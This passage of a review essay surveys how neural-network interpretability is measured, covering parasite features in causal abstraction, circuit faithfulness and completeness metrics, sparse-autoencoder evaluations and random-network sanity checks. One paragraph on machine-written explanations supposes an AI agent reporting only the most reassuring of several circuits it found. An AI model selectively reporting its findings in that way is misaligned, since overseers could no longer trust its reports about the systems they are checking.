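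There is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, and a map restricted to being linear may miss it. A more powerful map may find it, but may also find information the network does not encode. The paper's title calls this a dilemma, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer does control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose a negative value there gives "is" and a positive value gives "are". A researcher now swaps the activations along a third direction, at 45 degrees to the other two:

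| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, after a swap with the woman | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The reading along the 45-degree direction is the sum of the two values divided by √2, which is −1.06 for the man and 0.35 for the woman. The swap raises this reading by 1.41, and because the direction is at 45 degrees to both of the others, each of their values rises by 1. The verb becomes plural, as if the model used the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper calls this a parasite feature. Its experiments, which used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such features in pre-trained models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

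In this example, a designer could detect the parasite by comparing the two sentences without intervening. The value along the verb direction is −0.5 in both, so gender does not normally affect it. The swap also creates a gender value of 0, which neither sentence produces. Real parasites may be harder to detect, because directions in a trained model are rarely as isolated as an unconnected neuron.

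These results limit what researchers can conclude from successful swaps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is. But designers have other evidence. Nanda and colleagues read the adding network's cosines and sines directly from its weights, without a trained map that could have supplied them. Causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information, but this doesn't show that researchers using several methods can't find a network's encoding when it has a definite one.

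### Computations that happen to work

The arguments so far are compatible with a trained network carrying out some procedure that people could understand if they found it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram argued that there is usually no such procedure. Lillicrap and Kording reach a similar conclusion, but from the amount of detail in the world rather than from the way training works.

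His argument depends on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody could learn its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. A light that repeats a cycle of seven colours is reducible, because anyone can find its colour at step 1,000,000 by dividing the step number by seven and taking the remainder. For some very simple programs, nobody knows such a shortcut.

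Wolfram trained systems he calls rule arrays, which are much simpler than ordinary neural networks. A rule array is a grid of black and white cells. At each position, one of two simple rules determines the cell's colour from its neighbours in the row above, and the choice of rules serves the same purpose as the weights in a neural network. He trained the arrays by changing one randomly chosen rule at a time and keeping the change unless it made the result worse.

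One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. Different training runs found different solutions, most of which looked like complicated behaviour that happened to last 50 steps. A person can construct a simple solution by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but training normally didn't find it.

He made a similar comparison with a function of three inputs called rule 30, which one can write as

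a XOR b XOR c XOR (b AND c)

An array built by hand from this formula is easy to follow. The arrays that training found were considerably smaller but looked random. Wolfram concludes that training selects whatever works from an enormous supply of complicated programs, most of them probably irreducible. Designers can trace every step of the computation, but they should not expect a general explanation of why it gives the right answer. He also thinks that networks would probably lose much of their success if they were forced to be understandable.

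Wolfram holds that every irreducible system still contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that follow simple laws, as the pressure of a gas does. He leaves open whether the pockets in a neural network include anything people want to know. A supporter of interpretability could describe features and circuits as such pockets.

The main weakness of the argument is that it confuses having no shortcut to a result with having no short description of the process. Rule 30, a program that repeatedly applies one formula to a row of cells, has no shortcut as far as anyone knows, but its complete description fits on one line and a child could carry it out. A forward pass through a language model takes only a few dozen layers, so designers have little need for a shortcut to the output, but they lack a short description of the computation. A process can have no shortcut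 and still be easy to describe, so irreducibility alone would not make a network incomprehensible.

The evidence from trained neural networks is mixed. Gradient descent alone produced the adding network's algorithm, which has a short description, and induction heads recur in separately trained language models. Neither result would be likely if training picked working programs more or less at random. But most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to add used neither of the procedures they could identify, and some of the tiny networks in *AlgZoo* still have not been fully explained.

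Those failures might show that no short description exists, or only that nobody has found one yet. A proof that none exists would settle the question, but there may not be one. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any consistent set of mathematical axioms, there is a length beyond which the axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular object's shortest description is longer. The claim that a large network has no short description could therefore be true but unprovable, though finding such a description would refute it. In very small systems, people can list every candidate up to a certain length, much as Wolfram identified the two smallest arrays of his type that compute rule 30.

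For larger networks, researchers could build control networks that follow a known short procedure, disguise their weights to look ordinary, and mix them with trained networks of the same size and ability. If analysts regularly recovered the hidden procedures but kept failing on the trained networks, their tools would be less likely to be the cause of the failures. If they failed equally often on both, the experiment would mainly show that the tools were poor. The disguise would need care, since an easily detected procedure would make the comparison unfair.

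### Explanations that no person has read

Some parts of a network may have short descriptions even if a complete description of the network is far too long for any person to read. Researchers might then leave most of the reading to machines, as they have already started to do in both attempts to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. AI agents can also run ablations and trace connections. Such agents might one day produce a complete explanation of a large model that other programs check but no person ever reads in full.

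Good precedents support the view that designers would then have access to the learned computation. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem on the strength of a computer's checks. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but we don't call airliners inaccessible to their makers. Checking a result can also be much easier than finding it. An agent might need enormous resources to find a small circuit for one input, but a designer can confirm the result without trusting the agent, in a single run, using a short program that a person wrote and understands.

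This works less well for claims about every input, which are also hard to check. Formal proofs, which a simple program can verify, may help with some of these claims. For most others, designers would have to rely on tests, which have the weaknesses described above. An agent might find a dozen circuits that pass the tests and report only the most reassuring. It might also report a parasite feature as a real one. If the agent that writes the explanations and the agent that checks them are copies of one model, they may well make the same mistakes. The agents are also trained networks, so unless people can check their results independently, part of the problem becomes how to understand the agents.

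Philosophers may object that even if an explanation is perfectly reliable, designers who have never read it know only that it exists. Such designers would know much less than Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, and even she might not understand the network. If a person and a computer can count as a single investigator, which Beisbart leaves open, the pair may understand the network, but without the computer the designer would have only a collection of correct answers.

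For many purposes, correct answers about a network are enough, and designers can test some of them with simple experiments. But to understand why the network works, or to notice a danger that nobody thought to ask about, someone must grasp at least the outline of the explanation. How much access designers gain would therefore depend largely on the explanation's form. Large software projects contain millions of lines that no one person has read, but a programmer can open any file and follow it, and summaries help them find the right file. A machine-made explanation with the same structure would give designers considerable access, but if people couldn't understand its individual pages, it would give them hardly more than the weights do.

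Designers could also spot-check the explanation if its pages were readable. If they read 300 randomly chosen pages out of a million and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pages were wrong. But almost 10,000 pages could still be wrong, and an error on just one of them might hide a rare but dangerous behaviour.

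## How interpretability is measured

The share of wrong pages in a machine-made explanation measures the explanation's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the network was easy to explain or whether a reader would understand the network.

Researchers use the word "interpretability" to describe networks, explanations of networks, and people's understanding of them. Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse transformers, measured networks when they compared the circuits in sparse and dense models that performed about equally well. Checking how closely a circuit reproduces a network's output tests an explanation. Measuring a person's understanding requires testing the person, for instance by asking them to predict what the network will do with a new input.

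A network can do well on one measure and badly on another. The nine numbers of the XOR network describe it exactly, but they don't help a reader who can't tell from them what the network computes. Most published measures evaluate explanations, probably because a computer can calculate them without asking people questions.

### Size against accuracy

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out a great deal, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Research on text summaries has found that the further they abstract from the original, the more sentences they contain that the original does not support. He sees the same trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness in networks. The best explanation is then the simpler model that minimises

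discrepancy from the network + λ × size of the simpler model

where λ sets how heavily size counts. Suppose engineers have three sets of rules that imitate a network. The smallest set has 10 rules and disagrees with the network on 20% of inputs. The others have 100 rules and 5% disagreement, and 1,000 rules and 1% disagreement.

| Imitation | Total for λ = 0.01 | Total for λ = 0.001 | Total for λ = 0.00001 |
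|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rules, 20% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 100 rules, 5% | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 rules, 1% | 10.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Each value of λ favours a different set, so the network has no single interpretability score until someone decides how much length matters. Plotting discrepancy against size avoids that decision. A network whose curve is lower than another's at every size is more interpretable by this standard. If the curves cross, which network is more interpretable depends on how long an explanation the reader will accept.

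Søgaard points out that the discrepancy is a loss and the size is a regularisation term (a penalty on complexity), so researchers could use learning theory to prove guarantees about explanations. But if the discrepancy compares only outputs, an imitation can score perfectly while working differently inside, as the two XOR networks do. Size is also only a rough guide to readability, since *AlgZoo* includes tiny networks that are still unexplained.

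Researchers still plot similar curves. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding connections, so a circuit's size means little unless its accuracy is also reported. They also plotted circuit size against the capability of the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents this as a frontier along which more sparsity gives smaller circuits but worse performance. Unlike Søgaard's curve, which compares explanations of one network, this one compares different networks.

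### Faithfulness

Researchers who claim that a circuit performs a task usually test it by ablating the rest of the network. They need a number m for how well the model does the task, and often use its score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 when they ablate everything, and 3.3 when they leave only the circuit running. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

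= (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The subtraction matters most when the ablated model still does well. If the ablated model scored 3.0, the circuit's score of 3.3 would be only 0.3 higher, out of a possible 1.0. Its faithfulness would then be 0.3, even though 3.3 is 83% of the full model's 4.0.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applies this formula to circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, and Arora and colleagues used it in 2026 for circuits of neurons. Other papers do not subtract a baseline. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, a model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". To calculate a circuit's faithfulness, the researchers run the circuit alone and divide the probability it assigns to "eat" by 0.98. For 14 of 15 further examples, they found circuits of no more than 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at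 least 0.95.

Faithfulness also depends on the circuit's size, since a circuit that contains the entire network is perfectly faithful. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, therefore measures faithfulness f at many sizes k, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the full model), and combines the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when it is higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is better when it is lower. With three evenly spaced sizes, each is simply an average:

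| | f at small size | f at medium size | f at large size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Method B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Method A has the better CPR because its circuits do the task better than the full model, presumably by omitting parts that work against the right answer. Method B has the better CMD because its circuits behave more like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a research competition that used both scores, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

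*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying parts with a negative effect, because including them in a circuit lowers faithfulness and makes CMD worse. Both scores also give little weight to small circuits, because circuits with more than a tenth of the connections account for 90% of the range of k. These larger circuits are the least likely to be readable.

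### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right output. A circuit containing only A therefore reproduces every output but omits half the mechanism.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced two further criteria, completeness and minimality, to deal with such cases. It studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". On average, the full model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one. The circuit fell 0.46 short of this, achieving 87% of the model's performance. A cruder circuit built for comparison fell only 0.1 short, although it omitted two groups of attention heads that the researchers had found to be involved.

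For completeness, the circuit C must go on matching the network M when someone removes the same parts K from both:

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)| should be small for every K within C

If K is A, removing it makes the circuit output 0 for an input of 1, while the network still outputs 1 because of B, so the circuit is incomplete. GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When the researchers removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

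A large circuit has too many subsets K to test them all. The researchers tested random subsets and whole groups of heads and found only small differences. But a search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit was far from complete by this criterion.

Many researchers now use a simpler test, in which they remove only the circuit as a whole and see how much of the performance is left:

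completeness = (m(M without C) − m(nothing)) / (m(M) − m(nothing))

If the model in the numerical example still scores 1.2 without its circuit, the result is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. A perfect circuit gets 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a version of this test, citing the concern that sampling too few subsets gives unreliable results. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses faithfulness and completeness to judge circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

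The simpler test can miss a backup. Suppose A and B both get their input from a shared unit S, and the circuit consists of S and A. This circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing it also cuts off B, so nothing is left and completeness is a perfect 0, even though the circuit omits B. The original criterion would detect B because it also tests removing A alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes completeness as challenging to test and adds that circuits people found by hand are a doubtful standard of comparison, since they may be wrong.

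Minimality requires every component of the circuit to be necessary. If components A and B can do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a naive test would classify both as unnecessary. The criterion therefore requires only that removing a component makes a large difference after some other set of components has been removed. A meets it because A is essential once B is gone. For every head in the GPT-2 circuit, the researchers found a set of components such that, once the set was removed, removing the head as well changed the score by at least 1% of its original value.

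In November 2026, Gao and Gao still applied all three criteria in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied how the language model Qwen3-4B works out from a dozen examples which sentences to label "foo" and which "bar". They did not run the test that removes other heads first, but they found that no single head was necessary, since the most important one changed the preference for the right label by only 0.14. They therefore describe whole populations of heads. This account may well be accurate, but it gives designers far more parts to track than a minimal circuit would.

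### How the ablation changes the score

All of these scores depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. They may set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or replace it with its value from a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they retested the GPT-2 circuit, its score, originally 87%, rose above 100% under some reasonable procedures and fell below 0% under others.

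Part of the reason is that the ablation helps determine the task. If a name comes next in every test sentence, replacing an activation with its average preserves the information that a name is due, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Setting the activation to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever decides that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from written instructions, for which the correct circuits were known. Three automatic search methods seemed to fail on these transformers, but recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit as to define the correct one.

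A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit's faithfulness, without a baseline, is 100%. If researchers calculate the percentage for each prompt first, they get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts. On the real GPT-2 circuit, some prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands.

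Gao and Gao had similar trouble. When they replaced the outputs of heads outside their circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit completely lost its preference for the right label, and random sets of heads did no worse. When the replacements came from prompts that used the same pair of labels, a slightly enlarged circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the preference. A final version with 189 heads preferred the right label more strongly than the full model did. This version succeeds if the goal is to find the parts that do the task, but not if it is to match the model.

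A score also applies only to the prompts tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections on variations of the task with names. An automatic method had found one of these circuits using sentences with two people. The circuit scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.41 on a version with filler.

### Sparsity and loss recovered

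A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of features, and researchers usually judge it by how few features it uses and how well the model works with the rewritten activations. The usual measure of sparsity is the average number of features active per token. To measure the effect on the model, they compare its loss, which is higher when it gives lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 9.0 with the activations set to zero, and 3.3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Then

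loss recovered = (9.0 − 3.3) / (9.0 − 3.0) = 5.7 / 6.0 = 95%

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. An autoencoder with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

The missing 5% in the example can matter a great deal. A rise of 0.3 in the loss means the probability of the right token typically falls by about 26%. If the whole rise comes from one token in ten, the right token becomes about 20 times less likely in those places. The percentage also depends on the model's loss with zeros. If that loss were 33.0 instead of 9.0, the same reconstruction would recover 99%.

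Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require more features than the last. The last few percent may therefore contain most of a network's features, including those for rare situations.

The percentage can be high even when no one can interpret the features. An autoencoder that copied every neuron would recover 100% and explain nothing new. Researchers therefore need to report sparsity as well, which leads back to a curve like Søgaard's. But a short list of active features can still be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried a single measure, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally agree with their own sense of which features were interpretable. They wrote that they had found no satisfactory single measure, and used several signs at once, including inspection by hand. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still reported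 both the reconstruction error and the number of active features for their transcoders.

### Scores for labels

Automated explanation scores test whether a label for a neuron or feature has any predictive value. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL used them, and Bricken and colleagues used them on features. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads texts along with the feature's activations and writes a short label.
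2. A language model that sees only the label and some text predicts the feature's activation on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by calculating their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the text has four tokens:

| Token | the | cat | Monday | March |
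|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is high, at 0.87, even though the label leaves out the response to months. Bricken and colleagues found that their interpretations of features fitted strong activations better than weak ones, so a correlation that mostly reflects strong activations can make a label look better than it is.

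The score covers what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore also gave a model the labels and asked which tokens each feature would make more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons (chance is 50%). They also considered a stricter test: replacing all of a layer's activations with predictions from the labels and measuring the loss. They estimated this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices.

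Commentators were still using these scores in October 2026, when they compared Cammarata's results with the old ones for GPT-2 XL. But a score may be low because the models write or use the labels poorly, and even a high score shows only that a language model can use the label. People might do better or worse than the models.

Human evaluations are less common. For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, paid participants rated how interpretable features and neurons were, and rated features significantly higher. Such ratings measure whether a feature or neuron seems to make sense to a person, but not whether the person could use it to predict anything.

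A better test of understanding is to use an explanation to make a prediction that could fail. *Interpretability in the Wild* described GPT-2 as finding the right name by detecting which name appears twice. That explanation predicts that GPT-2 should make more errors when an added sentence repeats the right name, so that both names appear twice. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time in this case, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without the explanation. Measuring how much an explanation helps would require comparing the predictions of people who had read it with those of people who had not.

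### The complexity of a computation

Every measure of labels depends on concepts that people or language models already have. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring the network's computation directly, but circuit researchers seem to have made little use of these measures in 2025 and 2026.

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, measure how much the ReLUs in a network switch on and off. A ReLU that is always on just passes on its sum, and a chain of such steps is equivalent to a single step. One that is always off contributes nothing. Only the switching adds complexity. They write z = 1 when a unit's sum is at least 0 and z = 0 when it is negative, and define the complexity of a layer as the entropy of its patterns:

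H = −Σ p(z1, z2, …) log₂ p(z1, z2, …)

The sum runs over all patterns of on and off, and p is how often each pattern occurs in the data. With four equally likely inputs, the XOR network from the first section has one pattern half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, so its complexity is 1.5 bits. In the AND network, one unit never switches and the other is off for only one of the four inputs, which gives 0.81 bits. Jurafsky and Martin's version of XOR also gives 0.81 bits, because the sum in its first unit is never negative and so that unit never switches.

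The complexity measure describes an aspect of how a network computes, and it can differ between two networks that compute the same function. It does not identify the function, since networks that compute different functions can have the same complexity. Because a linear computation counts as having no complexity, the paper adds a separate measure, effective dimension, that responds to units working in their linear range.

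The complexity of a whole network is the sum of the complexities of its layers. Each layer's complexity has to be estimated, because a layer with 64 units has about 18 billion billion possible patterns. The result depends on the data as well as the weights, so the same network can have a different complexity on a different set of images. The measure also works outside artificial networks and has been applied to recordings from the visual cortex of a mouse.

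### Statistics of the weights

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*, treat a network as a graph, much as other researchers treat cities joined by roads. They calculate the mean and variance of the weights in each layer. They also calculate the strength of each unit, which is the sum of its incoming and outgoing weights, with the bias added once for every incoming weight. The fluctuation of a layer is the spread of its units' strengths:

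fluctuation = √(average of (strength − mean strength)²)

These statistics can be identical for a network that computes XOR and one that computes AND. In the XOR network, each hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1, so its strength is 1. In the AND network, h1 has incoming weights 1 and 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 1, so its strength is (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + 1 = 1. The strength of h2 is also 1, because its only nonzero weight is its outgoing weight of 1. The fluctuation is 0 in both networks.

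La Malfa and colleagues recognise that measures based only on weights ignore the input, so they add versions that use it, including the sum a unit receives on a particular input and the unit's activation. These do separate the two networks. For the input (1, 1), unit h1 has an activation of 0 in the XOR network and 1 in the AND network.

The experiments used groups of 30 networks trained on simple images. The statistics distinguished networks by architecture, number of layers and activation function, all of which designers already know. The statistics may still help an engineer notice that training has gone wrong, for example if the weights become very large, but they do not describe the learned computation.

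### Interactions between inputs

A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University measures which parts of an input a network uses together. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, mask some parts of an input, such as patches of a picture, and record the network's score v for the right answer. For two parts a and b, the AND interaction is

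I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

If v(a) = 1, v(b) = 1, v(a, b) = 5 and v(none) = 0, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Each part is worth 1 by itself, and having both adds another 3. If a is a dog's eye and b its nose, the network treats the combination as evidence of a dog beyond what either provides separately. For a larger set S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets T:

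I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of parts in S. This number, the order of the interaction, serves as a measure of its complexity. There is a similar formula for OR interactions, where any one part is enough. If either part alone gives a score of 3 and both together also give 3, the AND formula produces 3 for each part and −3 for the pair, while the OR formula produces a single interaction of 3.

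The interactions add up exactly to the network's score for every possible masking. This is true of any function, so it is not evidence that the network works by combining these parts. The finding that few interactions matter is more informative. Cheng and colleagues found an average of about 22 important interactions per picture of a handwritten digit and 46 per small colour photograph. Low-order interactions were more stable than high-order ones when noise was added to the input, and separately trained networks were more likely to share them.

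To study the inside of a network, they train a linear classifier on each layer's activations and calculate the classifier's interactions. In most of their networks, the early and middle layers picked up many interactions that the final answer did not use, and later layers removed them. This method shows how the evidence changes from layer to layer, but not which weights or units change it. Interactions calculated from the final output show even less about the mechanism, since they are identical for the two XOR networks.

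The number of subsets also grows quickly with the number of parts, so Cheng and colleagues calculated interactions among only a small selection of patches or words. The results depend on what replaces a masked part, just as faithfulness depends on the ablation. Cheng and colleagues replaced masked parts with the average value in images and a special token in text, and they acknowledge that such choices can introduce bias. If a different replacement raised v(a) from 1 to 2 in the example, the interaction would fall from 3 to 2, even though the network was the same.

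## Whether interpretability metrics detect learned computation

A network with random weights has an architecture and produces activations, but it has not learned anything. Researchers can use such a network as a null model by comparing its score on an interpretability metric with that of a trained network. If the two scores are about the same, they must reflect something other than learning, such as patterns in the input or effects of the architecture.

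The best-known precedent concerns saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, but others, such as guided backpropagation, still outlined the object in the picture even though the network could no longer recognise it. A simple edge detector draws similar outlines, so a map can look convincing without depending on anything the network learned.

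### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained tables that turn tokens into activations and activations into token scores.

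They trained separate autoencoders on each version, and a language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the main test, a language model read a label and some text with certain tokens marked, then judged whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

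In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the trained and random versions had overlapping results. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores therefore separate trained from random models least well at larger sizes, where designers most need to understand the models. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

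One control did score near chance. The researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. A good label score therefore requires some consistent relation between words and activations, which a random network also has. Every "Stark" enters it with the same embedding, and the random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. One feature in a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The language model labelled it as a feature for people or entities with authority over something.

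Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for the similar scores. One is that text already consists of many sparse features in overlapping directions, and random layers preserve this structure. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list with few active features and D contains their directions, then multiplying by a random table of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so researchers can still use an autoencoder to look for them. The other explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs. Small experiments partly supported both explanations, but the paper does not determine which matters more in transformers.

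The features did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. They used the entropy formula from the last section's complexity measure, but here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token, in the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represented more abstract things, but generally stayed low in random models.

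Entropy alone would be a poor measure of learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and accurate labels, meaning that one description covered responses to many different words. The average label score obscures these features because it also includes the many that respond to a single word.

The result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. A label score can therefore fairly measure whether people can describe a feature without being evidence that training produced it.

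### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways. They fixed the directions of the features at random values, or fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active, or let the directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points. They then compared these restricted autoencoders with ordinary ones on four common measures:

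| Measure | Fully trained | With a restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels (chance is 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as a profession, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing related ones | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might replace the features for Paris with those for Tokyo. It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. For labels, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.40 above chance and the restricted one scored 0.37 above chance.

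However, these figures understate how much the autoencoders needed to learn. The best results mostly came from the version whose directions could move, and that version could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space the researchers used typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

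The stricter versions are better null models, and three of the four measures distinguished them from ordinary autoencoders. With fixed directions, the share of variation rebuilt fell to 0.58, and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. With fixed activation weights, only about 30% of features had labels scoring above 0.7. The fourth measure, detecting a concept from one feature, worked as well with random directions as with trained ones, at 0.70 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its 73,728 features are likely to match any given concept by chance.

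Other measures have passed similar tests. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations on two image datasets. Two scores based on matching features to concepts, and a third called TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both alternatives. The MS score barely did so on either dataset, and the FMS score did so on only one. A measure that passes on one kind of data may therefore need retesting on another.

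Comparing against null models doesn't reveal every mistake, since a score may rise with training and still be higher for the wrong explanation. Testing an explanation on new inputs helps, as it did with Sutter and colleagues' maps, but researchers can't do this if they have already used every relevant input to fit the explanation.

### Networks with a known computation

The most direct way to check an interpretability method is to use it on a network whose computation is already known. The XOR network in the first section is a tiny example, since a person chose its weights. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, produces such networks for transformers by converting a short program into weights.

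Suppose the program calculates what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets. A programmer writes it in two steps. The first marks each opening bracket 1 and every other token 0, and the second averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler reserves separate places in the list of activations for the token, its mark and the average. It sets the weights of one layer so that its units write the mark, and sets the weights of an attention head so that the head gives equal weight to every token so far and writes the average. After "( a ( b", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5. No training is involved, and the programmer knows which components belong to the circuit.

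Miller and colleagues traced the apparent failure of three search methods to mismatched ablations in the comparison used to judge them. They could do this only because they knew the circuits of their compiled transformers. With an ordinary language model, they could not have told whether the methods or the comparison was at fault.

Success on compiled networks is weaker evidence, because a method could succeed there by relying on properties that trained networks lack. In compiled networks, each variable has its own place, so nothing is in superposition, and most weights are zero. They also have no backup components like the ones GPT-2 small uses to copy names.

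InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks for testing interpretability methods, uses gradient descent to train each network to carry out a known program. The researchers choose the program and assign its steps to particular components. During training, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and penalise the network if its output differs from what the program would give after the same swap. They also penalise it if swapping the unassigned components changes the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and the circuit is known. But a person chose the algorithm, so a method that recovers it might do badly on a network that learned an algorithm nobody would have written.

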